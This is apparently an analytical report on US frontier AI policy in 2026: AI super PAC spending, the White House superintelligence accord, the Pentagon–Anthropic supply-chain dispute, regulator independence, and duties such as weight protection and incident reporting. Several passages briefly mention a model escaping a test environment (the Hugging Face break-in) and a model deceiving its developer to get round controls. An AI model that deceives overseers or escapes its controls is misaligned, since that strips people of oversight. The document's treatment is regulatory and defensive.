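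The networks also raised money that doesn't appear in the table. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), but the tracker shows only $80.8 million in filings from the network's committees. Part of the difference may be in an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

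### What the election money achieved

The networks' biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for a New York seat in the House of Representatives. Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, lost even though Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts that spending at about $15 million. Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but another advocate of regulation will probably take the seat, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

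Other results were mixed. Leading the Future backed the winners of all three Republican primaries it entered on the first night of voting in March, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency groups often lost in Illinois later that month. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's interviewees thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

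In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan also reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

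These defeats are weak evidence about the effect of AI money, because Republicans lost heavily across the country. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counts 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for the Democrats. Many of the losing candidates would have lost with any donor. Similarly, a victory in a safe seat doesn't show that the money helped, although the donor may gain an ally in Congress.

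Election spending may have its greatest effect by deterring legislators from proposing bills. A legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act now knows that it could draw $8 million in hostile advertising. Leading the Future copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured stricter rules. Nobody can count the bills that legislators decide not to write, so election results may understate the money's effect.

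### Can public opinion counter the industry?

In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent of US adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. But Stigler's theory is about people who want a rule but not enough to fight for it, and a survey can't measure how hard its respondents would fight.

Data centres have given people a stronger reason to act. Campaign Legal Center cites a more recent Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A family near a planned data centre may expect noise and higher electricity bills, so the burden is as concentrated as a developer's profits. The risk of an irreversible AI accident is spread across everyone, so there is no particular neighbourhood to organise against it.

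Public anger may therefore produce laws that do little about frontier models. WilmerHale says candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Congress could pass laws on all of these without requiring developers to test models for dangerous capabilities. Still, politicians who have to show voters they are tough on AI companies may find it harder to exempt those companies from state laws.

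The Democrats can't easily pass AI laws alone. Their 55 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and they lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override Trump's veto. But from January they can hold hearings and demand documents without his agreement. WilmerHale expects them to ask how developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and how officials have decided on AI export controls.

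### Why companies asked for rules in June 2026

After the government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, companies that had welcomed Trump's hands-off policy began to ask for formal rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that executives at frontier companies told Politico that Trump's improvised oversight did more damage than anything Joe Biden had proposed. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026), based on the same Politico article, quotes Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, who saw a "real need for a formal process" in place of one-off licences. Companies were also wary of pressing the White House for answers because it might respond with export controls.

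This change of mind makes commercial sense. A developer that knows it must wait 30 days can plan its launch, computing capacity and contracts around the wait. If it instead has a one-in-four chance of waiting 120 days and otherwise doesn't wait at all, the average is still 30 days, but it may have to pay for idle computers or disappoint customers expecting the model. It also can't be sure that officials will treat a competitor the same way.

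Developers can ask for clear rules without asking for strict ones. Published criteria, a short deadline and preemption of state laws could together leave a company better off than it was before June. The requests show that developers dislike unpredictable regulation, but not how much regulation they would accept.

The framework officials completed that summer made the process more predictable only for the companies that saw it. In September, more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their briefings.

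A developer that knows the framework can set up the right security and logging before it starts training. A newcomer may discover the requirements only when its model is finished, and have to delay the launch to meet them. Investors may also hesitate to fund a company that can't say when it will be allowed to sell its product. The disadvantage is small for most start-ups, whose models fall outside the framework. It grows as a company approaches the frontier, which is also when it begins to threaten the established developers.

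This is capture under Wei and colleagues' definition only if industry influence led to the secrecy. The White House may have had its own reasons for the secrecy, and officials can give large companies an advantage without being lobbied to do so.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is only two pages long. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes what each of its four layers requires:

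- **Internal controls.** Developers monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from getting into outside systems in unintended ways.
- **Internal checks.** A team inside the company makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- **Outside assessment.** An independent auditor or evaluator examines whether the controls work.
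- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, though it has no legal force, and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

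*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories had already adopted several of these practices. OpenAI's internal controls failed to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Outside auditors and independent board committees could find such weaknesses earlier, but their reports go to the company's own board, which can decide that a problem isn't worth a delay. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer that hides a serious incident from the state can face a fine, though a small one.

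A voluntary pledge can also weaken the case for a law, because politicians can tell voters they have already dealt with the problem. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which technical claims about AI safety shifted oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. Whether the accord weakens the case for a law depends on what Congress does next year. Until then, the accord may have some indirect legal effect. WilmerHale advises companies to consider voluntary commitments carefully before making them and to check that these match what they tell regulators. If a company promised outside audits and didn't carry them out, a state could accuse it of deceiving the public, as California has accused OpenAI of misleading people about safety.

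### Is support for regulation only self-interest?

Citation Needed notes that critics think Anthropic pushes policies that would benefit its business. Critics could easily explain away any contrary evidence, since even an expensive sacrifice might improve a company's reputation. It is easier to test the narrower claim that a company supports only rules that would cost its competitors more than itself.

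*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulation to keep competitors out, and that lawyers, doctors, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens may also try to capture an AI regulator. The industry's history is only a rough guide to AI developers' behavior, however, because earlier technology companies seldom asked for any regulation of their main product.

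A developer's position on exemptions for small companies is more direct evidence of its motives, since a developer that wanted to keep newcomers out would oppose the exemptions. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law could still hurt large rivals with weaker safety practices, so Anthropic's support doesn't rule out a wish to burden Meta or xAI.

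Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would ask for strict enforcement of rules it already met. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement of SB 1047, which looks more like an attempt to limit its own costs. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported the RAISE Act only after Hochul had removed the bill's strongest provision, so its record fits a simple preference for light rules.

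A developer that sincerely supports regulation should also accept being put at a disadvantage to its competitors. Anthropic did so when it delayed training its next model, although the delay was short. Musk's support for SB 1047 is harder to interpret, because at the time his company xAI was behind OpenAI, which he was suing.

A company's motives may be easiest to judge when its market position changes. If Anthropic fell behind and still supported Amodei's proposed waiting period for every frontier developer, or moved ahead and accepted a longer wait for the leader alone, self-interest would be a poor explanation for its position. If a company backed a rule only until it became expensive, that would confirm the critics' suspicion. A company's position on enforcement would also be evidence, especially whether it supported a well-funded regulator, auditors it couldn't choose, and fines large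 enough to affect it. Legislators could help by publishing the amendments each company requests.

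## Can a government that buys and promotes AI also regulate it?

A government that wants AI for its army and its economy has reasons to be lenient with the companies that make it, but it may want to punish a company that refuses its demands. In nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, the United States eventually took the job of promoting the industry away from its safety regulator, but there is little proof that this alone made those industries safer. The conflict is harder to remove in AI because it exists across the whole government. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic showed how a powerful customer can hurt a developer for limiting what its model may do.

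### Customer, promoter and regulator

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By May 2026 it had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies on its classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was not one of them. The Commerce Department helps American companies sell AI abroad, blocks some exports and tests new models. Wayne Crews of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute concludes in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* that the government is no "neutral arbiter" of AI safety. He wants the government to do less, though his conclusion could also support a more independent regulator.

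An agency's decision depends on which losses it counts. Suppose the military would lose $500 million by waiting three months for a new model. The wait would prevent an accident that has a one-in-fifty chance of happening and would cost the country $40 billion. Waiting would save the country $800 million on average, so the country should wait. But if only a tenth of the damage would fall on the military, waiting would save the military $80 million on average, and its officials will want the model now.

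A regulator that thinks only about safety would insist on waiting. It would do so even if the chance of an accident were one in a hundred, when waiting would save an expected $400 million but cost $500 million. Separating regulation from promotion therefore replaces a bias toward promotion with a bias toward caution, and is more worthwhile when the possible accident is very large.

### Three regulators that had two jobs

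In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. It told the Atomic Energy Commission, which also made America's nuclear weapons, to encourage the new industry and keep it safe. By the early 1970s critics, including scientists at the government's own laboratories, were accusing the commission of playing down doubts about the emergency systems that cool an overheating reactor. The 1973 oil crisis also made politicians want a single agency to develop every kind of energy. In October 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and moved research and weapons elsewhere.

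The Federal Aviation Administration had a duty to promote aviation from its creation in 1958. In May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The agency's staff had already raised serious concerns about the fast-growing airline, yet after the crash the transportation secretary assured the public that ValuJet was safe. Congress removed the duty to promote aviation that October, but the legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they wanted to address public perceptions and did not intend to change how the agency worked.

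The Minerals Management Service leased parts of the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In 2008 government investigators found that some employees in its royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil company staff and had sexual relationships with them. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would break up the service. By October 2011 separate bodies handled revenue, leasing and safety.

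### Did separation make these industries safer?

The evidence that separating regulation from promotion improves safety is weak. The Three Mile Island accident happened less than five years after Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both, and a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude remained at the new regulator. Reactors became safer in the following decade, but by then their operators were also inspecting one another's plants, so the split may not be the reason.

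The risk of dying in American commercial aviation fell by about 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Newer aircraft probably account for much of the drop, along with a joint programme in which airlines, manufacturers and officials studied safety data to find hazards before they caused crashes. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of its safety checking to Boeing's own employees, and congressional investigators blamed both Boeing and the FAA. Congress had removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation two decades earlier, but the agency still depended on Boeing's expertise.

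Offshore, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2016 that reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in safety oversight.

Before-and-after comparisons also overstate the benefits of these reforms. Politicians reorganise a regulator after a disaster, and disasters are rare, so the next few years would usually look better even without reform. For example, the year of the ValuJet crash was unusually bad because TWA Flight 800 exploded two months later, killing another 230 people.

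Separating regulation from promotion makes it easier to know whom to blame, since a safety agency can't excuse a failure by pointing to the industry's growth. But it can make officials too cautious, because they get blamed for accidents and rarely for power stations that don't get built. Fifty years after the US separated the two jobs for nuclear power, politicians gave the regulator back a little responsibility for promotion. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power, and in 2025 Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

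### Why the conflict is harder to remove in AI

Congress could separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission, because that one agency did both. With AI, the military, the intelligence agencies, the Commerce Department and the White House all want American companies to succeed, and all answer to the president. Moving AI testers to a separate agency would achieve little if the president could still overrule them. Fixed terms used to give nuclear commissioners some protection, but in June 2025 Trump fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, years before his term ended.

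The government also has very few suppliers of frontier AI to choose from. Boeing is the closest comparison, because it is the only American maker of large airliners and also a major defence contractor. The United States grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, two days after China and one day after the European Union. US officials said they had been waiting for data, which may be true. Unlike grounding an airliner, shutting down a frontier model that the government uses to analyse intelligence would weaken the government's own defences.

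An AI regulator would also be harder to staff than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited experienced inspectors from the agency it replaced. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to regulate them work for the developers, and many of the others work for security agencies. A regulator that hired from neither group could be very independent but lack the expertise to do its job well.

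### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

Anthropic says the military had used its model Claude since March 2025 under a special policy that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", and Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except those two.

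The Pentagon did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful operations. It grew more suspicious of Anthropic when, after the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael cited the episode in a memorandum as a reason to fear that Anthropic might disable its own software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

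Anthropic argued that its models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law was outdated. A promise to obey the law would not have addressed either concern. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a commander can satisfy it by deciding to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. American agencies have also bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) lists analyzing location records among the uses Anthropic wanted to prohibit.

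The argument about weapons was partly hypothetical, because in April the military was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon. It may not stay hypothetical, because in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) mentions reported threats to invoke the Defense Production Act or to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the government badly needs Anthropic's product and the second implies that it considers the product too dangerous to use.

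Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within a day or so, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI took note of what had happened to its competitor.

### Two laws, two courts, two answers

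The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August, along with an order to contractors. She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon can still stop buying Claude, as Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) points out, but under her ruling it cannot punish Anthropic outside their contract.

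The other designation rests on a 2018 procurement law that defines risk more broadly. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review this designation, which it upheld by two votes to one on 25 September. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to stop it working. The majority decided that no bad motive was necessary, because the law's definition depends on a supplier's actions and not on its reasons for them. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch and could not reach Claude on classified systems. The majority replied that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever.

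The majority had a point about dependence, since a new version of a model, unlike a tank, may refuse work that the last one did. But every frontier developer trains new versions, so this definition of risk also fits OpenAI and Google. Anthropic differed in that it had refused the Pentagon's terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the same demands or risk the same label. At the hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation.

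The two courts also differed on motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for what it said in public, while the appeals judges attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's rejection of a contract term. Both could be right, because they reviewed different measures. The rejected term can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why a company that supplies the army with boots should have to stop using Claude for unrelated work such as writing adverts.

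On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on them. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

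### How much can a customer control?

A government can use its purchasing to make products safer without passing a safety law for the whole market. In 1964 Congress told the agency that bought the federal government's cars to set safety standards for those cars. The government bought fewer than one in a hundred new American cars, but manufacturers also fitted many of the required features, such as padded dashboards, to cars they sold to the public. A government could similarly buy AI only from developers that protect their model weights, report incidents and admit outside evaluators.

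Safety conditions in government contracts should work for precautions that cost little and that a company would naturally apply to all its models. They would not make up for the sales a company loses by holding back development. A contract worth at most $200 million would cover only a quarter of the roughly $800 million in sales that Anthropic may lose through its six-week training delay. Contract terms can also serve purposes unrelated to safety. In July 2025, for example, Trump ordered agencies not to buy what he called "woke AI".

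In February the Pentagon used its buying power to pressure Anthropic to remove limits. The contract gave it little leverage, since its maximum value of $200 million was 1.4 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $14 billion. Hegseth's order to contractors was a much bigger threat. If companies that bring in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue had left, it would have lost $1.4 billion a year, seven times the contract's maximum value. Taken literally, the order also covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and provide much of Anthropic's computing power.

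Anthropic survived the government's pressure easily. On 28 February Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States, and by May the company's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion. The Congressional Research Service notes that some defence contractors stopped using Claude, but also that OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon reportedly led people to delete ChatGPT. Consumers partly offset the government's pressure, but a smaller developer that sold mainly to defence contractors would not have had their support and might have dropped its limits before the deadline.

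The Pentagon's safeguards were weak when it asked suppliers to give up theirs. Bot Mutiny cites a Government Accountability Office finding that the department's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In February 2026, the month of the ultimatum, the department had filled only three of its ten posts for responsible AI.

Several Democrats in Congress have proposed deciding by law, rather than in contract negotiations, whether a machine may choose whom to kill. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes a bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin that would ban the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance or for lethal drone strikes that no human has explicitly authorised. If it passed, contracts that allow "all lawful uses" would exclude much of what Anthropic objected to, and the limits would apply to every supplier.

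### Should security agencies judge frontier models?

Some tests of AI models require secret information that companies are not allowed to hold. To check whether a model gives away nuclear weapon designs, for example, testers must know which details are correct and dangerous. Anthropic has worked on this since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies also know which foreign hackers are active and what they are trying to steal, and they have long experience of guarding against spies.

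Intelligence agencies that test AI models have their own uses for what they find. The National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret to use for spying. The agency's tool for exploiting the flaw leaked in April 2017, and the next month others used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. An agency that tests a model good at finding such flaws may likewise want to exploit some of them before anyone fixes them.

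Favouritism is also a danger. Under Trump's June order, an NSA official decided whether Anthropic's models faced review while the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, was fighting the company in court. There is no evidence that the dispute affected those decisions, but a company in Anthropic's position would have good reason to wonder whether it did.

Other departments can also pressure developers. After the June export controls, a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked". A day later, Michael announced that the Pentagon still considered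 the company a supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*), and neither he nor Lutnick mentioned a safety test.

Unpredictable pressure can also defeat the government's aim of promoting American AI. Senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that the administration's improvised decisions gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese open models.

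Intelligence agencies' expertise is a good reason to let them test models and explain the results, but a much weaker reason to let them decide which companies may sell a model. That decision also involves commercial and political interests, about which the agencies have no special knowledge. A separate body could receive their secret findings and make the decision, as long as some of its staff had security clearance.

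### Where the United States and Britain put their testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the American government, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency with a long reputation for neutral measurement. But that agency is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre, which had been called the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It therefore tests American models for dangers while helping their makers resist other countries' rules. The June order gave the NSA a role, which moved some of the most sensitive judgements from the Commerce Department, which promotes AI companies, to the Defense Department, which buys from them.

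Britain put its AI Security Institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes AI. In February 2025, ministers renamed the institute, which had been called the AI Safety Institute, and on the same day announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. The institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, a branch of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, so it can draw on secret expertise without being part of a spy agency.

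The two arrangements are similar on paper, and neither is independent, but they have worked differently in practice. The British institute publishes many of its findings, while the American centre is reportedly no longer allowed to. Britain also provided more initial funding, giving the taskforce that became the institute £100 million in 2023, whereas Congress allowed the American body up to $10 million for 2024.

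The British institute may find it easier to be candid because most of the companies it tests are American. Its treatment of Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be a better test of its independence. The institute also risks less by being candid than a regulator would, because it cannot stop a release and its findings do a developer little harm. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament, and they could cut its budget or silence it without one.

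## Which risks and which companies should a regulator's mandate cover?

Even an independent regulator needs a law that names the dangers it should prevent and the companies that must obey it. The best candidates for coverage are the few largest developers, regulated as whole companies, and the mandate should include loss of control as well as misuse. Legislators could begin with incident reporting and the protection of model weights, which face the least resistance. A limit on the speed of development would be much harder to pass, and it is also the measure developers are least likely to adopt on their own.

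### Six duties and five interests

The table rates six possible duties for frontier developers against the three government interests and two company interests. The ratings are editorial judgements, not findings from a source, and some are close calls.

| Duty | Strategic lead | Preventing non-state misuse | Avoiding irreversible accidents | Profit | Speed of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
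| Protect model weights | For: theft gives a rival the model | For: thieves can remove safeguards | For: nobody can recall stolen copies | For, up to a point: the weights are the product | Slightly against: security slows researchers |
| Test for cyber and biological misuse | Mixed: tests reveal useful abilities but may cause delay | For: officials learn what criminals could do | Slightly for: hacking skill helps a model escape | Mixed: safeguards reassure some customers and annoy others | Against: release comes later |
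| Test for loss of control | Mixed: armies need obedient models, but tests may hold up training | Neutral: the danger is not a criminal | For: tests may reveal a fault in time | Mixed: customers pay for reliability, not for avoiding disasters | Against: testing must start during development |
| Report incidents | Slightly for: officials learn of weaknesses, if reports stay secret | For: others can fix the same flaw | For: near-misses give warning | Against: reports invite lawsuits | Neutral: reports take little time |
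| Limit open release | Mixed: rivals lose free copies, but users may turn to Chinese models | For: users can strip safeguards from open models | For: release is permanent | Split: sellers of access gain, open publishers lose | Against for open publishers |
| Limit the speed of development | Against, unless rivals slow down too | Slightly for: defenders gain time | For: safety research can catch up | Against for one company alone, mixed if all must slow | Against |

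Protecting model weights has the broadest support. Developers already guard their weights, but probably not enough, because a theft would lose them only sales, while the thief's use of the model could also harm the public. A legal duty would therefore raise an existing standard. Testing for misuse is also feasible early, since governments already do it and developers have largely accepted it.

Incident reporting is unusual because it barely reduces a country's lead in AI, since it doesn't delay models, yet it is unlikely to happen without a law. A developer that reports a failure helps its competitors avoid the same mistake and gives plaintiffs evidence against itself.

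Requiring companies to report incidents doesn't guarantee honest reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for Governor Newsom, notes that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as it is for bad reactions to vaccines. According to the report, reporting is likely to work best when companies and officials both want to fix the problem, or when the law protects those who report. In aviation, for example, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. The report favors starting with a narrow list of incidents, because a long one can make the important reports hard to find.

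California's list of reportable incidents may be too narrow. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer could lose its best model to a foreign spy and not have to tell the state. The law does cover a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test for such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. But an escape like the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody, might not qualify. A better law would cover every theft of frontier weights and every escape from a test environment. It would also need inspectors because, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement of SB 53 relies on media reports, whistleblowers and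 the attorney general's suspicions.

Testing for loss of control needs a regulator more than testing for misuse does. Developers have little reason to look for rare faults that would mostly hurt other people, and security agencies focus on hackers. Loss-of-control tests are also less reliable than misuse tests, so a law could start by requiring developers to run them and keep the results, and set pass marks later.

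Companies disagree about limits on open release, and these limits achieve little if a comparable Chinese model is free to download. They make the most sense for a model well ahead of every open one.

A limit on the speed of AI development has the worst prospects, because it conflicts with the incentives to seek a strategic lead, profit and speed. But a regulator could also add the most by setting one. In Gan's model of the race between developers, one company holding back achieves far less than a common rule. Competition law discourages companies from writing such a rule themselves.

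### When a rule on users makes products less safe

A law could apply to uses of AI, to models or to companies. Use-based rules apply to organizations such as a bank that uses AI to screen borrowers or a hospital that uses it to triage patients. They suit harms that depend on the setting, such as unfair lending, but not frontier risks, because a bank can't tell whether a developer has accidentally trained a model to deceive people.

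Rules on use can also burden far more companies than rules on developers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss Texas bill HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs and to services such as loans. They think a business might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advert.

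A weak safety rule for companies that adapt a model can even reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a producer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist, such as a medical software company, that adapts it for sale. The producer first chooses how much to spend on safety and performance. The specialist can then raise either one but can't lower it. Customers pay more for a safer or better-performing product, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the producer's model, the finished product or both, and companies that stay in the market always comply.

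In the paper's main example, the companies split revenue equally. Each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and a company that adds x units pays x². Each company therefore gains 0.5x − x² from its own addition, which is highest when x is 0.25. Without any rule, the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. The table below applies these formulas to several rules. Performance works the same way as safety, and its level is the same in every row.

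| Rule | Producer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Producer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| Specialist must reach 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| Producer must reach 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.373 | 0.400 |
| Producer must reach 0.3 and specialist 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

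A minimum of 0.4 for the specialist lowers the product's total safety from 0.5 to 0.4. The producer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 whatever the producer does, so it stops spending on safety. It saves 0.0625 and loses only 0.05, its half of the fall in revenue. The specialist then does just enough to comply. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. Below 0.375, the producer would lose more revenue than it saved.

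A minimum of 0.6 for the specialist makes the product safer, but the specialist bears the whole cost and loses two-thirds of its profit. If the producer must also reach 0.3, the product is just as safe and both companies earn more than they would without any rule. They can't get this result by promising each other to spend more, because the specialist would gain by breaking its promise once the producer had spent its share.

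Laufer and colleagues prove that, in their model, there is always a weak rule that backfires if costs rise with the square of effort and both companies would spend on safety and performance without regulation. In simulations, weak rules can still backfire when the companies negotiate how to split the revenue before they invest. A weak rule never backfires when it applies only to the producer.

Real markets may be less prone to the problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models several competing specialists and finds no backfiring, and a weak rule has no effect. In its model, the companies negotiate the producer's fee after the producer has chosen its level of safety, so a producer that neglects safety gets paid less. This seems closer to how frontier developers sell access, since customers can examine an AI model before they agree to a large contract. However, the paper deliberately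 leaves out catastrophic risks, and neither model counts harm to outsiders.

Both models still give legislators a reason not to put the whole duty on the companies that adapt or use AI. The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 avoids this by requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Most companies that only deploy AI would fall outside the bill's direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

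### Counting computation

Laws that regulate AI models usually identify them by the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^26, and SB 53 uses the same number.

A computing threshold exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Developers can also estimate the computation before they start training, so they know whether the law will apply. They can't measure a model's dangerous abilities until they have trained it, or count its users until they have released it.

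But a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training computation doubles about every six months. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds equals only about 20 months of growth, and a threshold set at the frontier would be 64 times too low after three years. It would then cover many ordinary models and distract officials from the dangerous ones.

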